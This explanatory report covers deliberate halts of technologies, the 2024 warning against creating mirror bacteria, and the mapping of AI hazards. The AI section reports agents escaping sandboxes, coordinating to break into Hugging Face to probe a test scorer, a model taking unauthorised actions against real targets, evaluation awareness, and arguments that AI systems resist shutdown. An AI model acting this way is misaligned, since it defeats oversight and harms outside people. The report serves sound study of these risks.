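The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has assembled about 160 candidate cases of restraint. He discusses some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they decided against. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers had given it up for political or moral reasons.

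The examples are fascinating but very mixed:

| Why the technology stalled | Examples | Relevance to deliberate halts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle, which reached weaving in 1733 after thousands of years of hand looms | None |
| Cost, difficulty or a better rival | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Slight, though fear of accidents also counted |
| Politics and rivalry | A Soviet computer network, French hovertrains | Shows that delay is possible, but for unrelated reasons |
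| A ruler's policy | Japan's restrictions on firearms for about 250 years | Substantial, in a country that kept most foreigners out |
| Danger, treaties or public pressure | Most of the 31 to 38 national nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered | Direct |

Maas admits that it is difficult to establish why any given technology was abandoned. He mentions a theory that electric cars declined in early twentieth-century America because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range, which may be enough to explain the decline. He credits treaties with ending American weather modification during the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed the programme and five years before the treaty against such methods.

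In Maas's stronger examples of restraint, the technology usually needed a long development programme with uncertain results and nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for artificial intelligence, and he does not claim that history provides a recipe for restraining it.

### Six cases of protest

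Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, asked whether protest, in a broad sense that includes open letters and lobbying, had helped to restrain technologies. He selected six areas in which the commercial and strategic pressures, or the reasons for restraint, resembled those around AI, and in which protest might have made a difference. He then estimated how much more likely each outcome was because of the protests:

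| Outcome | Increase in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate policy in 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30 to 60 |
| European halt on approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10 to 30 |
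| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

An increase of 30 points might mean that an outcome's probability rose from 20 to 50 percent. Harrison made these judgements alone after two to four hours of research on each case, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He acknowledges rival explanations. For example, the SPICE team postponed its experiment partly because some of its engineers had applied for a patent, and the ETC Group's letter against the experiment came out later the same day. He also left out some well-known cases, such as America's supersonic airliner, because rising costs and technical problems may have mattered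 more than protest.

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is Harrison's most striking example, because it succeeded within about three years, against rich companies and without any disaster caused by the crops. But the halt was regional, as farmers in the Americas kept planting them and Europe imports large quantities of modified soya for animal feed. Harrison's estimates are also lowest for international rules and for decisions about nuclear weapons, where a government's own calculations mattered more.

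A protest can succeed in restricting a technology and still do harm. One reader, Geoffrey Miller, replied that several of the successes looked to him like mistakes, because he more or less supported nuclear power, genetically modified crops and geoengineering. If AI Impacts is even roughly right, nuclear restrictions alone cause thousands of deaths a year. The best counterexample is the restriction of CFCs. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) presented United Nations figures showing that it avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Harrison cites an estimate that the treaty restricting them would have been worth $3.5 trillion to the United States, at a cost of $21 billion, even if the country had acted alone. CFCs were also unusually easy to give up, since the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from the substitutes.

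### How often do halts work?

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these collections, because Maas, Harrison and AI Impacts all searched for cases of restraint. That calculation would require a list of every serious attempt to halt a technology, including the failures. If 100 of Maas's cases were deliberate halts, they would be half of 200 attempts but only 2 percent of 5,000. Maas is right that many cases of restraint have been forgotten, but so have many campaigns that achieved nothing.

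Sceptics choose their cases too. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* that powerful general-purpose technologies always spread eventually, citing the Ottoman Empire's late adoption of printing and Japan's long isolation. Harrison replies that restraint lasted for centuries in both cases, and that even a short delay may be valuable. He also thinks technologies developed by lone inventors are a poor guide to those controlled by a few giant companies.

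The cases show that a technology can be halted despite strong incentives to continue, and even late in its use, though technological momentum makes stopping harder. Germany closed working reactors, and Britain banned asbestos after a century of use. Most of the successes, however, stopped only an experiment, a use or one country's programme while the technology continued elsewhere. Ending a technology almost everywhere seems to need an affordable substitute as well as good evidence of harm, as with CFCs. Even then it may take a long time. More than 120 years after Lucy Deane's report, mines in a few countries still produced over a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

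## Mirror life: hazards mapped before the technology exists, 2019 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create bacteria made of mirror-image molecules. Some of them had until recently been working towards making such bacteria. The warning came at least ten years before anybody could make them, whereas Lucy Deane reported on asbestos 19 years after mining had begun.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

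Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't rotate one to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things can respond very differently to the two forms. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are chiral too.

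Living cells mostly use only one of the two mirror-image forms of each building block. According to the World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, natural amino acids, which make up proteins, are almost exclusively left-handed, while sugars, including the sugar in DNA, are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and all of these molecules would have to reverse at once. Chemists can already make individual mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

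With suitable food and no other organisms around, a mirror bacterium would live much like an ordinary one, but its interactions with other organisms could be dangerous. Immune cells recognise microbes with receptors that fit the shapes of microbial molecules, and these receptors may not fit the mirror images of those molecules. Immune systems also cut up foreign proteins and use the fragments to alert other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies. Bacteria get through the skin and gut lining all the time, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear a mirror bacterium, even slow growth might eventually kill the host.

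Outside the body, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria, and single-celled predators eat many more. Phages could not infect a mirror bacterium, and predators might not be able to digest it. Most natural antibiotics would probably not work on it either.

An ordinary germ that evades one of these defences still faces the others. A mirror bacterium's reversed chirality could weaken them all at once.

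### From research goal to warning, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to suggest adventurous research for the US National Science Foundation to fund. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes their enthusiasm for mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make mirror drugs. The foundation awarded about $4 million to four researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, to find out whether a mirror cell was possible. Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

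The first warning came in 1992, when chemists reported the first mirror protein and others at Purdue University briefly pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people took this up, because a whole organism seemed so far off. By 2019 it was closer than the workshop's participants realised. Chemists who built mirror molecules and biologists who assembled synthetic cells knew little about each other's progress, and no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended.

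Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who had argued for open research on gene drives, began looking into mirror life with a 2019 biosecurity research grant from Open Philanthropy. Over dinner in February 2022, he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. From late 2023, a growing group tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten life on a vast scale.

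Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps, in which chiral receptors must detect an invader before the body makes antibodies. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

"We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times (2024). "And we failed." Their failure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the group had no organism to test. It could only look for a flaw in the argument by searching existing research, much of which concerned other questions. Open Philanthropy, which helped bring the group together, was also looking for catastrophic risks. But most members started out sceptical, and some stood to lose their own research.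 Adamala and her colleagues gave up their work on mirror cells.

### What the technical report concluded

The group published a 299-page technical report on 12 December 2024, together with a summary in *Science*. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, are fairly confident about molecules and much less so about ecosystems:

| Claim | How confident the group was |
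|---|---|
| Natural phages could not infect mirror bacteria | Practically certain |
| Mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants | Likely |
| They would escape many of their other natural enemies | Likely |
| They could grow outside a laboratory | Plausible |
| They could invade many ecosystems and infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, often fatally | Could not rule it out |
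| Countermeasures could stop them from spreading | Very unlikely |

Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in the group, called mirror bacteria's resistance to phages "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). The group had made a strong case that mirror bacteria would be a hazard, but according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*, Michael Kay, a biochemist who also took part, said it did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

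It examined the obvious safeguard of making the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, as Drexler had suggested for his replicators. Evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and somebody could remove it on purpose. Even a carefully contained organism would prove to everyone else that mirror bacteria could be made. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat the world's forests and oceans.

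The group therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It asked funders not to fund such work and governments to consider controls on a few precursors, such as a complete mirror genome. It wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for drugs and research, and it thought most work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

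This is a moratorium that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. In practice it may be a ban, because the most convincing evidence that a mirror bacterium was harmless would come from making one. But the argument for the halt would be much weaker if tests with mirror molecules showed that animals' immune systems react strongly to a wide range of them.

### Who has responded, and who is bound

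*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) reported that governments had not yet set out any policy on mirror life. The 1972 convention on biological weapons does apply, however, because it covers biological agents whatever their origin. It prohibits a mirror bacterium made as a weapon but allows research for peaceful purposes, which is what participants in the 2019 workshop had in mind.

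The firmest new commitments came from funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders have announced that they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. Each promise binds only people who want that funder's money. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

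The other responses are advisory. A statement from the Asilomar anniversary summit in February 2025 supported the call for safeguards. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the technical report that year and endorsed its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief, *Mirror Life*, which recommends international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism. A working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is drafting recommendations on where to put those guardrails (*Mirror Life Policy Working Group*).

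The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The workshop neither sought nor reached a consensus. Some participants wanted firm stopping points, while others thought it was too early to choose measures because much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing.

The agreement is narrower than this list suggests, because the same people recur across it. Members of the original group co-founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop and supplies the secretariat for the Carnegie working group. Two of that working group's four co-chairs signed the *Science* article, as did Relman, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary. The German review and the National Academies workshop, where sceptics presented their views, are better tests of the argument than the number of institutions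 involved.

The most detailed plan comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that prevention has to work before the first organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs, so they put little trust in rules that tighten as evidence accumulates. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work with China from the start. They think secrecy would be impractical and dangerous, since it could start the race to make mirror life that it was meant to prevent.

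### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in this debate would allow mirror molecules and very few people want mirror organisms, but there is disagreement about the stages in between, especially mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and mirror ribosomes would make mirror proteins. Adamala would stop there because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and anything alive, and thinks mirror ribosomes might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can.

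Some scholars would decide which research to restrict as the work proceeds. John Evans and four colleagues propose predetermined points at which researchers would stop and reassess, an approach that *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025) places between permission and prohibition. In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) call their version "evidence gates". They would allow low-risk research, restrict work on self-replicating systems, and require a new review when research reaches certain scientific milestones. This resembles the phased testing that Kaebnick and colleagues recommended for gene drives.

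Checkpoints work if people can recognise the last safe one. If Zhu is right that the gap is wide, a review after the first mirror ribosome would come in plenty of time, but if Adamala is right, it might come after the hardest part was over, when any competent laboratory could carry on alone. Participants at the National Academies workshop could not agree on how steep this "slippery slope" would be. Because drawing the line too early would hold back some drug research, while drawing it too late might be an irreversible mistake, the earlier line seems wiser until somebody can show that the gap is wide.

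### The sceptics' case

Zhu also says that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. The people raising the alarm mostly agree, but they dispute that this is a reason to wait. In 2024 they estimated that creating such organisms would take 10 to 30 years, and RAND's Glickstein and colleagues (2026) gave the same range in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* in November 2026. Treaties and laws can easily take ten years, and progress could be quicker than expected. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that experts expect AI to help with some of the remaining obstacles, although current models make poor predictions about mirror molecules because they have so little data to learn from.

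The objection about severity is more substantial. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Much of the food in nature is chiral, and a mirror bacterium could not use a lot of it. Adamala and colleagues accept this but point out that the bacterium would have fewer enemies.

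A calculation with invented numbers shows why neither point is decisive. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond multiply at a rate of 1 per day and die at the same rate, so their numbers hold steady. A mirror version multiplies at only 0.3 per day, but it dies at only 0.1 because there are hardly any phages or predators to kill it. Its numbers rise at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day and double about every three and a half days, even though it is a poor competitor. If it can multiply at only 0.05 per day, it dies out. In a real pond, its growth rate would also depend on how much food the ordinary bacteria left over. Nobody has measured these rates, and measuring all of them would require making the organism.

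Other critics note that glycans, the carbohydrates on the surfaces of cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. This shows that immune systems can detect some reversed molecules, but not that they would react fast enough to an organism in which everything is reversed, especially if the first alarm fails, as Hand fears.

A halt might prevent medical research. Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. That is true of the drugs chemists make now, but less clear for larger molecules, where Zhu's ribosome might have an advantage. A halt can also discourage work that nobody meant to stop. Issues in Science and Technology reported in 2025 that scientists had widely stopped studying mirror organisms, and Ornes thinks some may be censoring themselves out of fear.

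Esvelt answers that no modest economic gain could justify risking humanity's whole future. The arithmetic favours him if one accepts his premise. If mirror organisms, as opposed to mirror molecules, would eventually be worth $10 billion, and the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, then creating them is a bad bet at any chance of disaster above about 1 in 10,000. Ellington puts mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but a ranking doesn't give a probability, and he also says that too much is unknown for a proper risk assessment.

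This kind of reasoning would condemn almost anything for which somebody can imagine a big enough catastrophe. Mirror life is a better candidate for it than most technologies because immunologists and ecologists can explain each step towards the harm and have experimental evidence for some of them, and because most of the benefits can be achieved in another way.

### Information hazards

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The risk can come from a detailed recipe, from an idea alone, or from drawing attention to something already public. For example, by 2011 two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. A US government advisory board asked journals to leave important details out of the teams' papers, then reversed its advice, and the journals published the papers in 2012. In *Mirror Life*,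 Biosafety Now contrasts the public argument over these viruses, which began after they had been made, with the early warning about mirror bacteria.

The scientists who were worried about mirror life still had to decide whether to discuss it publicly. A long report on how feasible and how deadly a mirror organism would be might inspire someone to make one. But the goal of creating mirror life was already public, since researchers had written about it and governments had funded it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-meant research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody objected. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published the same month, argues in its opening that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it".

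Publishing the warning in 2024 was probably right, because the few teams that could have made progress towards a mirror cell were the ones that most needed to hear it, and several of them stopped. A malicious reader would have needed a great deal of money and some of the world's best chemists. George Church, who signed the *Science* article, was more worried, and said that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. As the work becomes cheaper, more of the people who read such warnings will be able to misuse them, and the case for publishing details will weaken.

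The same problem affects research to fill in the rest of the hazard map. In January 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a framework for choosing which gaps to fill. Whatever framework people use, they have to consider whether an answer could change a decision and whether finding it would bring mirror bacteria closer. For some of the open questions, the balance looks roughly like this:

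| Open question | Could the answer change a decision? | Would finding it bring mirror bacteria closer? |
|---|---|---|
| How could inspectors detect a mirror organism? | Yes, especially if a halt fails | Hardly at all |
| How do immune systems respond to mirror molecules? | Yes, it could strengthen or weaken the case for a halt | Slightly |
| Which step towards a mirror cell is hardest? | Yes, it would show where to draw the line | Yes |
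| Which kind of mirror bacterium would do the most harm? | Hardly, if nobody should make any of them | Yes, and it would help anyone who wanted a weapon |
| Would a mirror bacterium survive in the wild? | Yes, perhaps decisively | Yes, because somebody would have to make one |

The first two are good subjects for research, and researchers have started on detection. In November 2026 a team from the universities of Strathclyde and Durham proposed adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring the direction in which the emitted light twists (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*). The team has not run any tests yet, but it plans to try the probes on ordinary cells, which doesn't require a mirror organism.

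False alarms could be a problem for such a test. If a probe gave a false alarm once in 1,000 samples, screening a million samples would produce 1,000 false alarms. Requiring a positive result from two probes that fail independently would reduce this to one, and the team suggests combining several. However, ordinary bacteria have some right-handed amino acids in their cell walls. If these set off both probes, the second would not help much.

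The hardest information to handle is which step in making mirror life is most difficult. People who draw red lines need to know this, but so would anyone trying to cross them. A government could collect this knowledge in confidence, but Kalra and colleagues think secrecy would make rivals suspicious, and Adamala and colleagues want research on countermeasures to be open and international. One compromise would be to publish the red lines and the general reasons for them, and have a small international panel compare the remaining technical obstacles. Scientists may not like having to take some of the panel's judgements on trust.

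### Why a halt is easier here

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror life with nuclear weapons, and the comparison shows how favourable the conditions for controlling mirror life are. By the time the United Nations first discussed controlling atomic energy in 1946, the United States had already used two bombs, and other countries wanted their own. Mirror bacteria do not exist, so no army depends on them and no company sells them. A state that released them would endanger its own people and crops, so they would be a poor weapon for anyone who understands the warning. Kalra and colleagues worry about people who reject the warning or think they could control the bacteria.

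Few people would have to cooperate to keep mirror bacteria from being built. In October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of no researchers who were trying to create them, and they estimated that a determined effort would cost $500 million to $1 billion. According to RAND's strategy, however, some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Even so, the unilateralist's curse is much milder when few groups are capable of the work. If each group has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent with three groups, compared with 64 percent with 20.

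Like the 1974 moratorium, the halt restricts very little of most biologists' work. They can still make mirror drugs and build ordinary synthetic cells. The leaders of the field are again among those calling for restraint. Unlike the organisers of the 1975 conference, they brought in ecologists and immunologists and considered deliberate misuse.

This situation may not last, because the permitted research will keep making the forbidden step cheaper, as Sandberg's argument about general progress would predict. The UN advisers have noted that recent work on mirror molecules could reduce the cost of making a mirror microbe. If the cost halved every two years, a $500 million project would cost about $16 million after ten. Glass can imagine a drug company that promises to make mirror life safely and asks everyone to trust it. Such a company would have a product, investors and perhaps patients waiting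 for treatment, and if it had its own money, a funder's promise not to pay for the work would not stop it.

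## Mapping the hazards of AI, 2000 to 2026

Advanced AI did not exist when people first studied its hazards, just as mirror bacteria did not exist when scientists warned about them. Companies have since built some of the AI that the early studies described, so those hazard maps can be checked against events.

In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to hasten the development of AI more intelligent than people. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such AI would probably be disastrous unless its designers first learned how to give it the right goals, and the institute began working on that problem. In 2003 Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the danger, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the earth, and then parts of space, into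 paperclip factories, without any malice towards the people in the way.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this reasoning in 2008. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has plenty of money and computing power, and keeps the same goal. A capable system will therefore tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goal, unless its designers prevent this. His example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would stop people from switching it off and try to break into other machines.

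This argument does not depend on how engineers build the machine, so people could make the argument decades early. For the same reason, it gave engineers little to work on, with no date and no experiment to run. The theorists also mostly imagined a single machine whose programmers had written down its goal. Nobody wrote down the goals of the systems that arrived in the 2020s, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing and then from rewards for good answers.

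### Five concrete problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, tried to draw a map that engineers could use. Dario Amodei was then at Google and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He and his co-authors thought that talk of superintelligence had led to needless speculation. They limited themselves to accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed machine-learning systems, and looked for problems that were ready for experiments. An imaginary robot that cleans offices illustrated all five:

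| Problem | What it means | How the robot goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The system damages things that its goal does not mention | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | It scores well in a way that defeats the purpose | It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a little of what it does | It cannot ask about every object, so it throws away somebody's phone |
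| Safe exploration | It does harm while trying things out | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those it learned in | It uses methods from an office on a factory floor |

The obvious remedies are harder than they look. To save the vase, a designer could subtract a penalty for changing the room:

reward = work done − λ × d(now, start),

where d measures how far the room is from its original state and λ sets how much that matters. But a robot with this reward would also try to stop everybody else from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising influence, using a measure of how precisely the robot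 can control what happens around it. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for one bit at most, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone.

### The break-in of July 2026

Ten years later, most of these problems turned up in a single accident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, as agents, meaning that each copy used software tools to work through a task by itself. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards that protect its customers because it wanted to see what the models could do.

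The agents found ways out of the sandboxes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to some of its private data.

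Many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they set out to cheat the program that scored the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported at the time that they were trying to steal the answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

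In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that cheating of this sort goes back at least a decade. The company had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag anything suspicious, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what this meant.

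At Armero, too, the information existed and nobody had a clear duty to act on it. OpenAI was in a much easier position than the Colombian authorities, because it could have switched off the hazard at any time. In its defence, knowing about reward hacking in general is different from expecting hundreds of agents to organise it together. One of the three investigators, who had studied such dangers professionally, published an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

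METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mainly at one week of activity. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say any important removal is noted in the text.

### How the five problems turned out

Reward hacking is the best documented of the five. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In 2016 the standard example was a program in a boat-racing game that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's retrospective analysis found that more elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more common during one training run,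 which then reinforced it.

The clearest evidence of side effects comes from an accident at AISI in July 2026. AISI asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software that a real person maintained. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

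This differs worryingly from the vase example, in which the robot breaks the vase because nobody has told it that vases matter. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that real people would suffer. Other companies' models gave similar results. Teaching a model what people care about therefore solves less of the problem than one might have hoped in 2016.

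METR's own investigation illustrates the oversight problem. Three people could not read all of its roughly 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. This used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. Developers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American policy institute IAPS, notes that two models released in 2026 had helped to debug the systems that evaluated them.

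The problem of safe exploration has appeared in software, though it once seemed to be a problem for robots. During training in May and June, before the July tests, OpenAI's agents tried things until some of them reached the internet without permission. By 4 July, heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal service. That episode seems to have harmed nobody outside the company, but it was still a failure of safe exploration because the learning process itself did the damage.

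Distributional shift is the least dramatic problem and probably affects the most people. Suppose a model answers 98 percent of questions correctly in English and 70 percent in Swahili. It scores 96.6 percent on a test where 95 percent of the questions are in English, but if half of users' questions are in Swahili, it will answer only 84 percent correctly. Testers who know the real mix can correct for this by weighting each Swahili answer by 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each English answer by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The correction fails for questions unlike any in the test, because there are no answers to reweight. These numbers are invented, but BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* reports that models still do worse in languages with less training data.

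OpenAI found that surroundings had a much larger effect on behaviour. In the same kind of test, its models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. This is good news for customers, but it also means a model's behaviour in one setting may be a very poor guide to its behaviour in another.

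All five problems have appeared, which is a good record for a list drawn up when the most celebrated AI system played Go. The record is somewhat less impressive because the categories are broad enough to fit many kinds of failure, and researchers had already seen reward hacking in games. The list was more useful for predicting what kinds of problems would occur than how serious they would be.

### What the early maps missed

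Like the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference, Amodei and colleagues chose not to cover deliberate misuse. They supported work on security and other social effects but limited their paper to accidents. A company that solved all five problems could still have sold an effective tool to criminals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that later surveys widened the field to include monitoring and effects on society as a whole.

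Each of the five problems concerns one robot, so they leave out cooperation between agents, which is a more surprising omission. In July 2026, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training that taught agents to work together openly. Other agents refused to take part in the attack, and a few tried to obstruct it. An analyst who studied one agent at a time would have missed most of this.

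The practical list of 2016 also has no entry for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Bostrom had foreseen this in his more speculative book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that an AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak, so its good behaviour would prove little.

### Racing through a minefield

A developer that knows about the hazards may still hurry. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, explained why in 2022 by comparing AI developers to people racing through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all of them. A developer may set off a mine by moving too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone more careless may take the lead and set one off instead. The comparison depends on the assumptions that very powerful AI may come soon, that it could develop dangerous aims of its own, and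 that people will find it hard to tell whether a given system is safe.

Charting a safe path, in this picture, means alignment research, the work of building AI that does what its designers intend. Karnofsky also wanted careful developers to look for dangers and warn everyone else, make agreements that reduce the pressure to race, and keep secret whatever would help careless developers catch up. He also wanted them to help governments detect dangerous projects, and to use safe AI to defend against unsafe AI. He doubted that the market would pay for enough of this, because making a product safe enough to sell may take much less effort than making sure it can never cause a catastrophe.

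Mapping the hazards of AI helps the people who do it avoid those hazards, and it may persuade others to slow down. If the mapping shows that the danger is small, careful developers can go ahead with fewer regrets.

The minefield analogy takes the race for granted, much as Drexler did with nanotechnology, but developers could also stop if enough of them agreed to. Another weakness is that every developer can cast itself as the careful one and treat its rivals' carelessness as a reason to go faster. Karnofsky warned of this danger, noting that companies would be biased towards thinking their own systems safer than other people's.

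Karnofsky has since changed his emphasis. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed him in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic, reported that Karnofsky strongly rejects the idea that all developers wish they could slow down and feel forced to race. Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at about 50%, even if people remain reckless, but insisted that they are taking far more risk than they should. If he is right that some developers want to go fast, an agreement to slow down will not appeal to them, and a hazard map has to change their minds or give others grounds to restrain them.

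### Registers, databases and an international report

Mapping AI's hazards is now a sizeable profession. Some of its methods come from industry, including the hazard and operability study and the fault tree. Developers have also borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case makes weak points easier to find because a reader can see which evidence supports each conclusion.

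The MIT AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere published in 2024, is the broadest register. The first version contained 777 risks collected from 43 earlier lists, and the total had passed 1,600 by 2025. The researchers sorted the risks by subject and by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it would occur before or after the system's release. On average, the earlier lists covered only about a third of the 23 subjects in the first version.

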